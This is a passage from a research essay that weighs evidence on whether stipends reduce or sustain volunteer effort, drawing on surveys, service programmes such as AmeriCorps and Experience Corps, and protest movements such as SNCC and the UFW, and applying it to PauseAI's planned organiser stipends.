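Frey and Goette looked for this kind of one-off loss in a Swiss survey by separating the effect of being paid at all from the effect of the amount. In Frey and Jegen's summary, receiving any payment reduced volunteering by about four hours, although they do not say over what period. Larger payments brought some of the work back. At the median reward, paid volunteers still worked less than they would have without pay, so making up the loss required a larger payment.

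Suppose, using invented figures, that paying volunteers at all loses a group four hours a month and that each €50 adds back one hour. A stipend of €100 would leave the group two hours worse off, and a stipend of €200 would break even. Frey and Jegen's summary doesn't give the real break-even sum, so we can't tell whether PauseAI's €175 would fall above or below it.

These volunteers did political work in local parties, interest groups, public services and local office, so they resemble AI risk campaigners more than blood donors or football coaches do. But the kind of post could explain part of the difference in hours. A paid seat on a local committee may involve only four meetings a year, while someone running an unpaid campaign may work every weekend. Frey and Jegen say the result holds after checks for reverse causation and for differences in how types of organisation pay. Those checks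 help, but a survey like this can still mislead if the researchers didn't adjust for the right things.

Cappellari and Turati (2001), in *Volunteer Labour Supply*, suggest that paying volunteers may also reduce their hours if it limits their choice of tasks. An unpaid volunteer at a charity can spend most of her time with disabled people, which she finds rewarding, and very little on office work. If the charity pays her, it may also require a fixed number of hours in the office, and she might then give less time overall because the work is duller. In that case, the charity could avoid the loss by paying her and letting her choose her tasks. PauseAI's requirement of six events a year takes away some of that freedom, though an organiser who likes running events may hardly notice.

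### What the Italian studies add

Cappellari and Turati studied only unpaid volunteering, so their data cannot show how payment affects it. Later researchers, including Tassi and Voorintholt, nonetheless cite the study as suggestive evidence that money reduces volunteering. The data came from a 1998 questionnaire answered by employees of an Italian energy company. Cappellari and Turati counted people as intrinsically motivated if they ranked solidarity as their most important value, and as extrinsically motivated if a better salary would be their main reason to change jobs.

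In a simple comparison, people who put solidarity first were about 5 percentage points more likely to volunteer often in social services. Those who cared most about salary were about 3 points less likely, although that difference could be due to chance. When the researchers tried to correct for the crudeness of these measures, the gaps grew to 18 and 13 points. The correction assumes that watching television and going to bars affect volunteering only through a person's motives, which is hard to believe because both also take up time that could be spent volunteering. Even if the corrected figures are right, they show only that people who care about money volunteer less often without pay, not that paying people makes them care less about the cause.

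Damiano Fiorillo studied payments to Italian volunteers and reached opposite conclusions in two versions of his paper. *Do monetary rewards crowd out intrinsic motivations of volunteers?* (2009) concluded that payment does crowd out intrinsic motivation, but the published article, *Do monetary rewards crowd out intrinsic motivation to volunteers?* (2011), concluded that it does not. Both versions adjust for the possibility that payment and motivation influence each other. The reversal suggests that the answer depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the analysis. Tassi and Voorintholt list the 2011 article among studies suggesting that payment reduces volunteering, which does not match its stated conclusion.

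Two more papers by Fiorillo give some evidence that payment is harmless or helpful. *Do monetary rewards undermine intrinsic motivations of volunteers?* found that volunteers who received rewards gave more hours a week. *Volunteers and conditions under which crowd-out effect could appear* used a 1998 survey of social care and education services and found that volunteers who received rewards felt more autonomous and competent. Self-determination theory predicts the opposite when people experience rewards as control. But organisations may give money to the volunteers they already trust with more freedom, so this finding is only weak evidence against the theory.

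### Sports clubs and the limits of matching

According to Tassi and Voorintholt, *To pay or not to pay?* (Dallmeyer, Breuer and Feiler, 2024) compared similar paid and unpaid volunteers in German sports clubs and concluded that payment appears to increase hours, retention and recruitment. This contradicts the Swiss result and is more favourable to payment than the German tax data. The two German findings may be compatible, since starting to pay a volunteer could help even if a later raise does not.

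The comparison with Switzerland is harder because both studies have to account for differences between paid and unpaid volunteers that existed before anyone was paid. Organisations may choose to pay people with rare skills, people who already give the most time, or people they are afraid of losing. Volunteers who are short of money may look for paid roles, while well-off volunteers may refuse the allowance. In the German national survey, 54% of paid volunteers were men, compared with 47% of unpaid ones, and the paid volunteers were on average almost three years younger. The Swiss Volunteering Survey found that one in five people who volunteer for organisations receive money beyond their expenses, and that men are paid more often than women and receive larger sums.

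Matching can reduce this problem. Researchers estimate how likely each person was to be paid, given her age, role and other recorded characteristics, and then compare paid and unpaid people with similar chances. Suppose a club pays 80 of its volunteer coaches and 20 of its volunteer bar helpers, and has another 20 coaches and 80 bar helpers who are unpaid. Each year 80% of coaches and 50% of bar helpers stay, whether or not the club pays them. As a result, 74% of the paid volunteers stay, compared with 56% of the unpaid ones. Payment appears to raise retention by 18 percentage points, although it has no effect. The gap disappears when researchers compare paid coaches with unpaid coaches, and paid bar helpers with unpaid bar helpers.

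Now suppose the club pays only the coaches who love the job most, and nobody has recorded how much each coach loves it. The paid coaches will stay longer than unpaid coaches of the same age in the same role, and a researcher who matches on age and role will attribute the difference to the money. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

PauseAI's preference for proven volunteers would cause the same problem in a comparison of its paid and unpaid organisers. The group could match recipients with unpaid volunteers who had done as much over the previous six months, which would be much better than matching on age and country. But if the organising director also picks people who seem to be getting keener, the recipients would probably do more in the next six months even without the €175.

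## Service programmes that pay regular volunteers a stipend

Several American service programmes ask volunteers for ten or more hours a week over most of a year and pay them much less than a wage. Running a local campaign branch is more like this work than like coaching football or giving blood. None of the programmes assigned stipends at random, so researchers again have to separate the effect of the money from differences between the people who take it and those who don't. But one programme, Experience Corps, had paid and unpaid volunteers doing the same work.

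### Tutors in Experience Corps

Experience Corps sends older adults into US primary schools to tutor children who struggle with reading. By 2009 it had about 2,000 volunteers in 23 cities, and about half received a stipend. In *A Case for Stipends in Volunteer Service*, McBride, Gonzales and colleagues (2009) interviewed 263 new volunteers at the start and end of the 2006 school year, including 83 who had dropped out by the end.

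Volunteers promised a set number of hours a week for the whole school year, and in return the programme paid them a stipend, regardless of income. Some of the money came from AmeriCorps, the federal agency for national service. Volunteers on AmeriCorps terms served about 15 hours a week for about $290 a month, or roughly $4.50 an hour. Other funders paid about $2.77 an hour.

| | Stipend (146 people) | No stipend (117 people) |
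|---|---|---|
| Hours a week | 14.5 | 7.8 |
| Months served | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| Finished the school year | 80% | 55% |
| Not white | 70% | 50% |
| Average annual income | $25,000–$30,000 | $30,000–$35,000 |
| Joined for altruistic reasons | 68% | 68% |
| Experience fell short of expectations | 4% | 14% |
| Benefits they reported (scale of 7 to 28) | 24.4 | 21.5 |

Multiplying the averages gives roughly 460 hours for a stipended volunteer and 180 for an unpaid one. Even if the stipend caused the whole difference, the programme had to pay for all 460 hours to gain an extra 280. At the AmeriCorps rate, each extra hour would have cost about $7.50.

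The equal share of altruists is weaker evidence than it looks. McBride and colleagues sorted reasons for joining into two groups, and put "need money" in the same group as reasons such as keeping the mind active or finding the programme interesting. More of the stipended volunteers could therefore have joined for the money without changing the totals. The sample is also so small that it could miss a difference of around ten percentage points. Still, if the stipend had mainly attracted people who did not care about the children, the share of altruists would probably have been noticeably lower among stipended volunteers.

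Volunteers with and without stipends both thought they had helped the children, made friends and used their time better, but those with stipends reported more of every benefit. Adjusting for volunteers' backgrounds and time served reduced the gap from 2.9 points to 1.6. McBride and colleagues suggest that the stipend may have made people feel recognised, or obliged to say that the year had gone well. The scores also include volunteers' impressions of how useful the teachers found them, and the teachers might have answered differently.

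### Who can afford to serve

Among the stipended volunteers, 63% said it would have been hard or impossible to take part without the money. People may exaggerate their need for a payment they want to keep, but the stipended group was poorer. For 27% of the stipended volunteers, the stipend did not cover the costs of taking part. A flat sum that replaces reimbursements, as PauseAI's does, can also fall short of some volunteers' costs.

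AmeriCorps Seniors runs two older programmes for volunteers whose income is no more than twice the official poverty level (AmeriCorps, 2025). Foster Grandparents help children, and Senior Companions help frail adults stay in their own homes. Tan, Georges and colleagues (2016) surveyed everyone then serving for *The 2013–2014 Senior Corps Study* and received 30,860 replies. The volunteers served 15 to 40 hours a week for $2.65 an hour, and their average age was 72.

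Foster Grandparents and Senior Companions are required to have low incomes, so their incomes don't show whether the stipend attracts poorer volunteers. Their racial mix is more informative. In a random sample, Black Americans made up 42% of the Foster Grandparents and 38% of the Senior Companions, compared with 26% of other low-income volunteers of similar age. Latinos made up only a slightly larger share of the two programmes' volunteers than of those other volunteers, and their share was larger still among low-income people who did not volunteer. Where the programmes operate and whom they recruit could explain some of this, but it fits the Experience Corps pattern. Together, these findings are good evidence that stipends can widen the range of people who serve.

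The Foster Grandparents had served for an average of 6.4 years and the Senior Companions for 6.1. Those figures probably overstate how long a new recruit will stay, because a survey of current volunteers misses most of those who left quickly. In a branch with two posts, for example, one volunteer might hold the first for ten years while ten people hold the second for a year each. The average stay would be about 1.8 years, but the two people present on a typical day would have served for an average of 2.75 years.

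Thousands of people have nonetheless served for years at $2.65 an hour, so a small payment does not always feel like an insult. *Formal Volunteering Among Economically Marginalized Older Americans*, a review of research on poorer volunteers, notes that some Senior Companions called the stipend essential to their basic needs. They also had trouble maintaining their cars and getting enough reimbursement for mileage.

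### Early exits from AmeriCorps

In the larger AmeriCorps programmes, many members serve full-time and live on an allowance. The agency's chief executive, Michael D. Smith, wrote in a public letter that members found the living allowance "simply not livable" and that it left many at risk of going without food or housing (AmeriCorps, 2024). He raised the minimum from $11 to $12 an hour, or $20,400 for a full-time year. He had hoped for $13 but did not have the budget.

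An AmeriCorps analysis of early exits (2024) found that members with family incomes of $40,000 or less were considerably more likely to leave early. Of members who had never been to college, 36% left early, compared with 20% of those who had. Poorer members are less likely to have been to college, but that explains only part of the income gap. If education were the only factor, the early-exit rate would be only about three percentage points higher among the poorest members than among the richest.

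AmeriCorps accepts that its pay may be too low for poorer members to continue, but it also suggests that some need more training or do not feel they belong. The education award may be another reason some leave early. Members who complete their service earn money towards college costs or student loans, on top of any living allowance, so those with no student debt and no plan to study have much less reason to finish. The award for a full-time term of 1,700 hours was $7,395 in the 2025 budget year, according to the AmeriCorps inspector general's *Review of National Service Trust* (2026).

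Poorer people therefore seem to be more loyal volunteers than richer people in Experience Corps, but less loyal in AmeriCorps. The most likely explanation is that the two groups depend on the money to different degrees. Most Experience Corps volunteers were not looking for work and used the stipend to top up other income, whereas a full-time AmeriCorps member may have to pay the rent with her allowance. A campaigner who receives €175 a month is closer to the Experience Corps volunteer if she has another income. If she doesn't, the stipend would cover far less of her living costs than an AmeriCorps allowance does.

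Part-time members tended to leave early more often than full-time ones. They are more likely to have a job or course competing for their time, and they have a smaller allowance to lose. The difference matters for campaign groups because a quarter-time term requires 450 hours in up to a year, close to the 416 PauseAI asks for. But members who had committed to only 300 hours, or a summer, left less often than most other part-timers. That is mildly encouraging for a six-month stipend, which would involve about 208 hours.

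Newer figures from one branch, Public Health AmeriCorps, are worse but overstate how many members leave early. By January 2024, 812 members had completed their terms and 794, nearly half of the total, had left early. The programme was young, and people who quit after two months are recorded long before people who finish. For the following year, AmeriCorps expected 35% to leave early.

AmeriCorps Seniors raised its stipend from $2.65 to $3.00 an hour in April 2020, the first increase since 2002, according to the Corporation for National and Community Service's *Senior Corps Volunteers Receive Stipend Increase*. By 2024 the stipend had reached $4.00, a total rise of about half. This was much larger than the German reform's 14% and could have provided a better test of whether more money keeps people. But the first increase coincided with the pandemic, and AmeriCorps did not collect data on early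 exits from its Seniors programmes.

### Is it the money or the agreement?

A stipend could lengthen service by letting people with less money take part. Volunteers could also stay longer because the stipend comes with set hours, training and a staff member who notices when they are missing. In Experience Corps, the stipended volunteers got both the money and a firmer agreement, so the difference between 80% and 55% cannot be credited to the money alone.

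The agreement also affected who joined the stipended group. A grandmother who plans to spend the spring with her daughter in another state cannot honestly sign up for the full school year. If she volunteers unpaid and leaves in March, she counts as an unpaid dropout, even though a stipend would not have changed her plans. The agreement also explains the gap in weekly hours, since volunteers on AmeriCorps terms promised about 15 hours and the stipended group averaged 14.5.

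McBride and colleagues did not compare stipended volunteers with unpaid volunteers who had made the same commitment, which would have been the useful comparison. A later study, *Engaging Older Adult Volunteers in National Service* (McBride, Greenfield and colleagues, 2012), came closer to separating the stipend from the way staff ran the programme. It used data from 208 Experience Corps volunteers. Good supervision, flexibility and recognition predicted who stayed. The stipend predicted how much volunteers felt they had gained, but it was not among the reported predictors of retention.

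That points towards the structure, though not conclusively. Volunteers rated the supervision themselves, and those who enjoy the work may both stay longer and think better of their supervisors. The kinds of support were also closely related, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. With only 208 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the stipend.

Other evidence leans the same way. *Institutional facilitation in sustained volunteering among older adult volunteers* (Tang, Morrow-Howell and Hong, 2009), a study of 401 older volunteers in 13 programmes, found that volunteers served longer where programmes offered more recognition and training, and for less time where they offered more incentives. But programmes may offer more incentives because they struggle to keep people, and 13 programmes is a small sample. McBride and colleagues also cite a 1998 study by Debra Mesch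 and others, in which AmeriCorps members who valued their stipend more served no longer than those who valued it less.

By contrast, *Motivation to Participate in Intergenerational Programs* cites earlier research on Experience Corps that described the stipend as essential for recruiting and keeping volunteers. Only about 30% of the volunteers in that research gave material reward as a motive, while about 60% gave altruism. These findings are compatible because someone can volunteer to help children and still need money for bus fare.

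The stipend probably matters most at the beginning, when it persuades or enables people to accept a demanding agreement. After that, volunteers seem to stay in large part because of the agreement and the staff who support it. Before paying stipends, a campaign group could test this by offering some unpaid volunteers the same terms.

However, this structure takes money and staff. *Federal Policies and Local Realities* (Nash and Bradley, 2006) describes a Senior Companion project in North Carolina that began with a federal grant of nearly $80,000 for 1988–89. It had 25 full-time volunteers on $2.20 an hour, a full-time director and a full-time assistant. At 20 hours a week, the stipends would have come to about $57,000, leaving about $23,000 for staff and everything else. Few AI risk groups could spare two full-time staff to manage 25 volunteers.

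### Attendance rules and supervision

Experience Corps required applicants to supply references, pass a background check and have an interview, and it trained those it accepted. Paid staff then monitored them at each site. These steps would weed out some unreliable people whether or not they later received a stipend.

Attendance figures are limited evidence of how reliable the two groups were once they had started. About 55% of stipended volunteers and 61% of unpaid ones took time off beyond the school holidays. Among those who did, stipended volunteers missed an average of 5.7 days and unpaid ones 4.3. Both differences could be due to chance. But the stipended volunteers served for longer and gave nearly twice as many hours a week, so they probably missed a smaller share of the time they had promised. The volunteers reported these figures themselves, and the figures do not measure how well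 anyone taught.

AmeriCorps has firmer rules. Under Nevada Volunteers' *Exiting Members* (2013), a guide for local programmes, members earn a full education award only if they reach the end date, complete the required hours and perform satisfactorily. Someone who stays to the end and does good work but falls short on hours gets no award. Members who have to leave for a reason such as illness get a share proportional to the hours they served.

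According to The Corps Network's *Guidance*, a document for organisations that host AmeriCorps members, programmes must pay the same living allowance each period and may not treat it as an hourly wage. A member who works fewer hours one week still gets her usual allowance, but must make up the hours later to earn the award. This arrangement would suit campaigning, where an organiser may work thirty hours in the week before a protest and hardly at all in the week after.

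A campaign group could copy the AmeriCorps award by holding back part of the stipend until the end of the term. I do not expect this to solve the problem of early exits, since many AmeriCorps members leave even though they stand to lose thousands of dollars.

 

Supervision can help volunteers without making them feel controlled, the danger self-determination theory warns of. In McBride and colleagues' 2012 analysis, volunteers stayed longer if they thought well of their supervision or had more flexibility. A school supervisor can help a tutor with a child who will not read, then let her continue on her own. PauseAI's monthly meetings might feel similarly helpful if an organiser finds a speaker for her next event or gets a question answered. They are more likely to feel like control if she spends the hour justifying her €175 stipend.

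A supervisor can also help by showing volunteers what their work has achieved. In research that McBride and colleagues cite, older AmeriCorps members who did not believe they were effective were more likely to drop out. A tutor can hear a child read better by the spring, but an AI risk campaigner may see no result for months. A supervisor who can tell her that a politician's office has started asking questions may do more to keep her than one who tracks her hours.

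### Paid and unpaid volunteers side by side

Hardly any of this research examines how unpaid volunteers feel about working next to paid ones. The Experience Corps figures offer only a hint, as 14% of the unpaid volunteers were disappointed with the experience, compared with 4% of the stipended ones. Resentment of the paid volunteers could be one reason, but the unpaid volunteers also spent less time in the schools and had less chance to get to know the children.

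The programmes' rules help explain the difference. In Experience Corps, volunteers with a stipend had promised to do more. Lutheran Social Service of Minnesota offers Foster Grandparents $4 an hour only if they serve at least ten hours a week (*Older Adults*). The federal government also created an unpaid programme for older volunteers, RSVP, which is open to people of any income. By the mid-2000s it had nearly 500,000 volunteers, about ten times as many as the two stipended programmes together, so paying some older volunteers did not stop many others from serving unpaid.

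PauseAI's preference for proven contributors is harder to explain to those who miss out than a rule based on hours or need would be. An unpaid organiser can accept that a colleague has promised more hours or has less money, but she may find it harder to accept that the group thinks her colleague is better. Publishing such a rule would not remove all the resentment, but it would spare people that comparison.

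Supervision can also create tension. The Corps Network says that AmeriCorps members who lead teams may not evaluate or discipline other members or sign their timesheets, and that paid staff have to do this instead. Under PauseAI's draft terms, an unpaid branch head could end up judging whether a friend should keep her stipend.

### When the funder withdraws

Federal grants usually cover about 90% of a Foster Grandparent project's costs, but a local organisation has to sponsor it. A mental health organisation in North Carolina had sponsored one such project since 1980. In May 2001, after state budget cuts and a reorganisation of mental health services, it warned the project that it would probably have to withdraw. Nash and Bradley describe a programme that had been growing steadily, and the sponsor's reasons were unrelated to the volunteers' performance.

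The same thing happened on a far larger scale in 2025. On 25 April, AmeriCorps ended 1,031 grants worth about $397 million and suspended 30,393 members. Courts later ordered it to restore some of them, and it gave members credit for hours they had been unable to serve. AmeriCorps' Office of Inspector General puts the cost of the resulting education awards at more than $23.8 million. The office that handles the awards had shrunk from 17 people to five, and members' requests piled up.

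Volunteers who receive a stipend lose part of their income when their programme loses its funder, a risk that unpaid volunteers do not face. A campaign group can protect its volunteers from this by offering stipends only when it already has the money for the full term.

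## Protest and organising movements that paid activists

Activists take sides in public, and opponents can accuse those who are paid of being insincere. Service programmes, by contrast, pay people for work that hardly anyone opposes. The evidence on paying activists consists of an experiment in Hong Kong and the records of a few movements whose members lived on very little.

### Counting the crowd in Hong Kong

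From 2003, people in Hong Kong marched every 1 July to defend and extend their political rights. About 50,000 people took part in 2017 and again in 2018. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, followed 849 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology through both marches.

In June 2017 the researchers offered a random selection of the students HK$350, about US$45, to help estimate the size of the crowd. The task took about five minutes, but students could do it only at the march. Some of the others got a similar offer to count passengers at a metro station the following weekend, and the rest got no offer. The metro offer tested whether the money itself, or gratitude for it, made students more willing to protest. Neither did, so the researchers combined the metro and no-offer groups into one comparison group.

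In 2017, 1.2% of the comparison group marched, and the march offer raised attendance by 10.6 percentage points. In 2018 the researchers offered nobody money to march. That year 2.5% of the comparison group marched, and attendance was 5 points higher among students who had received the march offer the year before. Among students who received the offer, only about 40 marched in 2017 and fewer than 30 in 2018, but chance is very unlikely to explain either difference.

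For every 100 extra students the payment brought to the first march, about 47 extra came to the second (the second effect divided by the first, 5.0/10.6), assuming the offer affected the second march only by getting people to the first. In the researchers' other surveys at the university, 24% to 43% of students who marched one year marched again the next. So students who first came because of the money seem to have returned at least as often as those who came without it.

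This counts against the idea that people who have been paid to protest will no longer do it for free. But hardly any of these students would have marched in 2017 without the payment, so, like many people in the longer field trials, they had little unpaid commitment to lose.

### Why some students came back

The researchers also varied how many of a student's classmates got the march offer. They divided the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year, because people who take the same courses tend to know each other. The table compares students who got the offer with students in the same group who did not.

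| Share of the group offered money to count the march | Effect on attendance in 2017 | Effect on attendance in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | +13.3 points | −3.3 points |
| 50% | +10.5 points | +2.9 points |
| 75% | +10.5 points | +8.4 points |

Whether classmates were also offered money made no clear difference to turnout at the first march, and each student seems to have decided alone whether to take it. A year later, the effect on turnout had lasted only in groups where at least half the students had received the offer.

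The researchers' explanation is that students who marched at the same time made friends, and then had someone to go with the next year. Attendance did not rise among classmates without the offer, as it would have if marchers had persuaded the friends they already had. Among students who planned to march in 2018, those with the offer in the 75% groups were the most likely to go, and more than 40% of them did. A friend who knows where to meet and how to get there can help someone follow through on a vague plan. The researchers found no convincing sign that a change in students' political views explained the pattern.

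The evidence on friendships fits this account imperfectly. Compared with classmates who had no offer, students with the offer were about 4 percentage points more likely to report new or closer friendships with politically active people in the 50% groups, but only about 2 points more likely in the 75% groups, where the effect on marching was largest. A typical 75% group also had only about seven students with the offer, and on average about one of them marched in 2017, so many students cannot have marched with a paid classmate. Students may still have talked about the offer or met people from other courses at the march.

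The experiment also provides very little evidence about people who get an offer when nobody around them does. About 20 groups were in the 1% category, and each had at most one student with the offer. At the attendance rates in the table, only two or three of those students marched in 2017, so any estimate of whether the effect lasted among them depends on what two or three people did a year later. The comparison between the 50% and 75% groups involves many more students, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

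The result may not apply to stipends. The payment was made only once, and it was not small for the time involved. J-PAL's *The Role of Protest Experience and Social Networks in Protest Movements* describes it as in line with local wages for the hours the researchers expected the task to take. Bursztyn and colleagues also paid for information about the crowd, because they feared that paying for attendance would attract people unlike ordinary protesters. A student could therefore tell her friends, and herself, that she had gone to help with research, which someone paid to hold a placard could not.

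In the American Economic Association's *Persistent protesting* (2021), Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, advises movements that want long-term commitment to work through social groups. PauseAI's ten stipends are spread over branches in more than a dozen countries, so most recipients could be the only paid volunteer in their branch. Putting two or three recipients in the same city would cost no more and would let them rely on each other when the work got dull.

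### Ten dollars a week in SNCC

In the early 1960s the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) sent organisers called field secretaries into the American South to help Black people register to vote. A fundraising appeal, *A Suggested Program of Support for the Student NonViolent Coordinating Committee* (1963), describes about thirty of them, mostly aged 19 to 23. They received about $10 a week in good weeks, plus reimbursement for car repairs, medical bills and other unavoidable expenses. Where they could, they relied on local people for food and lodging. The pay often did not arrive, and according to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Fundraising & the New York Office* it came to $9.64 after tax.

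Police had arrested one of these SNCC organisers 19 times, and another had spent 200 days in jail. Pay of $10 a week cannot have been their reason for accepting that. The money, together with free meals and beds, let people without savings work full-time. SNCC's experience shows that tiny payments can coexist with strong commitment, but it offers no comparison with similar people who got nothing.

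The $10 figure also applied to only some of the staff. According to New Politics, SNCC had 160 full-time staff at its peak, around the end of 1964, and its payroll was about $15,000 every two weeks, an average of about $47 a week each. The staff list from SNCC (1964) gives $10 for many field workers, who took the greatest risks, and $40 or more for people in the office.

Ruby Doris Smith Robinson, SNCC's executive secretary, listed about 100 people on the payroll in October 1966, at a cost of $10,000 every two weeks, or about $50 a week each. The staff had shrunk by more than a third, but average pay had not fallen. This suggests that low pay did not drive the decline, unless the worst-paid people left first, which would have kept the average up. New Politics attributes the decline to strategic mistakes, internal conflict, the exclusion of white members and a loss of funding. In *Organizational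 Report*, Robinson (1966) criticised public statements by SNCC's chairman, Stokely Carmichael, that helped its enemies attack it.

Her accounts also show that when funds run short, a movement that pays its staff regularly can have no money left for projects. The New York office, SNCC's main fundraiser, had sent $130,800 so far that year, but payroll had used up $132,672, and there was mostly nothing left to send to projects. Staff expect to be paid every fortnight, whereas new projects can be postponed. A campaign group that promises stipends could likewise end up with paid organisers and no money for flyers.

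SNCC also had trouble checking how its organisers spent money. According to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Accounting Department*, field secretaries were used to running their own projects and resisted oversight, and after a murder or a church burning they cared little about receipts. When the head office in Atlanta began paying some local businesses directly, a field worker complained that this made the project director look untrustworthy. The Washington office could not account for almost $2,000 of petty cash. A flat payment for expenses, such as PauseAI's, avoids many of these quarrels, but the group then knows less about where its money went.

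### Paid and unpaid staff in Mississippi

In Mississippi, SNCC worked closely with another civil rights organisation, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE). A former CORE field worker recalls in a memoir published by Alexander Street that CORE's standard pay was $30 every two weeks and that the two organisations' field staff had almost the same work and status.

Pay differences within the same team caused more trouble. *The Mississippi Staff Salary Story* (Jewett, 1965), a field secretary's memo, explains that people who happened to attend a late-summer staff meeting were put on the payroll, while others who were just as active were not. Those left off were supposed to get $10 a week, but there was no money for it, so some worked unpaid beside paid colleagues with no more experience.

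The staff agreed to replace this arrangement with a scale based on financial need. Jewett's first proposal would have changed weekly pay as follows.

| Number of people | Pay before | Proposed pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $50 |
| 5 | $25 | $25 |
| 13 | $25 | $15 |
| 13 | Nothing | $15 |
| Total for all 32 | $490 | $565 |

Thirteen people would take a 40% pay cut, and thirteen unpaid colleagues would start receiving some pay. The staff thought the old rate was more than they needed to live on in Mississippi, and they wanted to be able to review the pay scale at any time.

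The memo is a plan, so it does not show whether the money arrived or whether anyone left over the cuts. The activists also shared houses and faced the same dangers, which probably made it easier to share pay. Still, they had the same problem PauseAI would have if it offered ten stipends and had many more volunteers than that, and they dealt with it by agreeing on a rule together.

### Five dollars a week in the farm workers' union

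The United Farm Workers (UFW), a Californian union led by Cesar Chavez, gave most of its staff $5 a week plus room and board. LeRoy Chatfield, a former volunteer, counted more than 500 full-time volunteers in 1976. He recalls in *1976* (Chatfield, 2010) that the union gathered 850,000 signatures in 29 days that year to put Proposition 14, a farm labour measure, on the state ballot.

Some people stayed a long time on these terms. Marshall Ganz was the union's chief organiser for almost 15 years, according to The Austin Chronicle's *The Tumultuous Years* (2000). In the UFW Documentation Project's *Online Discussion* (2004), Pilar Pederson, who volunteered from age 17 to 19, recalls that the pay suited her because her family was middle-class and she could get more money from home if she wanted it. Five dollars a week looks much less adequate for someone with a child to feed and no family money.

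The union had always made exceptions. In 1966 or early 1967 it hired Fred Ross, an experienced organiser, on a proper salary, which it paid through an affiliated body so that it could say it paid none itself. By 1978 its 18 lawyers were each earning about $600 a month. That spring each asked for $400 a month more, which would have cost the union about $86,000 a year.

The Los Angeles Times' *Decisions of Long Ago Shape the Union Today* uses minutes and tapes of board meetings to reconstruct what followed. Chavez treated the request as a vote on whether the union should have paid staff at all, and warned that agreeing would end the volunteer organisation. Ganz and Jerry Cohen, the chief lawyer, argued that the union needed professionals who could afford to stay. Chavez won by one vote, and most of the lawyers soon left.

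The UFW seems to have lost its lawyers more because of a fight over control than because of low pay. Cohen said the dispute was about control, and Ganz later wrote that Chavez chose to force the issue and threatened to resign if he lost. Both men were on the losing side, but the wider record supports them, because people on every kind of pay were leaving or being forced out. In 1977 Chavez and his allies expelled volunteers on $5 a week, accusing some of them of betraying the union. In 1980 a dozen farm workers, elected by their colleagues, became full-time union representatives on salaries paid by the growers. Several leading organisers thought they were excellent, but Chavez fired them after they backed a rival candidate for the board in 1981.

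Others left after Proposition 14 failed, although the pay had not changed. In the UFW Documentation Project's *Online Discussion* (2004), Chatfield counts 40 departures in 1976 and 36 in 1977. He says former volunteers described working 14 hours a day, seven days a week, and then being crushed by the defeat. His count probably misses many people, since 40 would be only about 8% of the full-time volunteers. The union was also moving from consumer boycotts to elections in the fields, and someone who was good at persuading shoppers in Boston might be no use at organising farm workers.

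Former volunteers still disagree about whether mixing pay systems caused the damage. In the same discussion, Jose Gomez argues that giving some staff material rewards was "cancerous" while the union depended on people who worked for the satisfaction. Chatfield replies that in more than 30 years of paying salaries he never found a system that everyone thought fair. The timing supports Chatfield's side, because the union had been paying some people more for over a decade before the lawyers' request and grew for much of that time. The UFW tolerated mixed pay until its leaders stopped trusting one another.

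Low pay did not stop the union from finding new lawyers. Ellen Eggers, a former boycott volunteer who passed the bar exam in 1980, was happy to work for $5 a week. But Ganz thought the union could not replace in a few months what its lawyers had learned over 12 years. A campaign group that counts only filled posts would miss this kind of loss.

### Extinction Rebellion's living expenses

Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that began in Britain in 2018, paid some of its activists "volunteer living expenses". The BBC's *I gave up a six-figure salary to join Extinction Rebellion* reports that these activists could claim up to £400 a week, and that the payments came to about £130,000 over the summer of 2019, the movement's biggest expense. That was enough to pay about 25 people the full rate for three months.

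The top rate of £400 a week was more than a full-time minimum-wage job in Britain paid at the time. That made it closer to a salary than a stipend, although the movement called the recipients volunteers and presumably paid many of them less.

In October 2019 the Mail on Sunday named several people who claimed the money. Extinction Rebellion's *READ ALL ABOUT IT* (2019) confirmed that members received living expenses and presented the coverage as an attack that any group seeking change should expect. The movement already published its total spending, but being named in a national newspaper is much more personal. Anyone who accepts a stipend from a controversial group should know that they could be named too.

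The scheme also became more formal. By January 2022, Extinction Rebellion UK's *Cost of Living Support payments* (2022) distinguished three kinds of payment: living expenses, which might be subject to income tax and National Insurance; capped fees for self-employed volunteers who signed a service agreement; and reimbursement for spending with receipts. The document includes an apology in case the rules seem officious. PauseAI avoids much of this paperwork in the Netherlands by keeping payments below the tax-free limit, but a group that paid people enough to live on could not do the same.

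There seem to be no public figures on whether Extinction Rebellion's paid activists stayed longer than its unpaid ones. Any such figures would be hard to interpret, because the pandemic stopped mass protest a few months after the payments made the news, and people who could give up a job for the movement were already unusually committed.

### Friends, experience and responsibility

Freedom Summer, one of the riskiest civil rights campaigns, did not attract volunteers with money. In 1964, hundreds of mostly white students from outside the South went to Mississippi at their own expense to register voters and teach. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared applicants who went with applicants who withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who went had more experience of activism and more ties to other people who were going. In a passage that Bursztyn and colleagues quote, McAdam describes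 past activism and supportive networks as a "pull" that helps people act on strong beliefs.

This fits the Hong Kong result, and the people McAdam studied faced far more danger. But he did not assign friends at random. People who care most about a cause tend to make friends who share it, so some of the apparent influence of friends may be commitment that his measures missed. He was also explaining who turned up for a single summer, and volunteers who join with friends may still leave soon afterwards.

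The political scientist Hahrie Han, in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), distinguishes mobilising, which means getting as many people as possible to do something such as sign a petition, from organising, which means building relationships and giving people the skills and responsibility to lead others. The most active local branches in Han's research did both, but they may also have had better leaders from the start, so the comparison is only weak evidence that doing both made them more active.

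Han's distinction matters for the conditions a group attaches to a stipend. PauseAI's original terms asked for six events a year, which an organiser could run alone without getting to know the people who came. If she then left, the branch would stop. Asking her to train two people to run events without her would be just as easy to check, and those two could continue after the stipend ended.

### What the histories leave out

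SNCC and the UFW are famous partly because they found so many people willing to work for almost nothing. A group whose organisers quit after a month on $10 a week would have left few papers, so the surviving records make tiny payments look more successful than they were. Volunteers' recollections have a similar bias. More than 300 former UFW volunteers joined the online discussion in 2004, but someone who left after three weeks because she could not live on $5 a week was unlikely to be among them.

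Most of these movements also supported people who worked full-time and often lived in shared houses, whereas PauseAI's organisers would give eight hours a week alongside a job or degree. They would probably need less money to take part, but also have less reason to stay, because they could leave without losing their homes or most of their friends.

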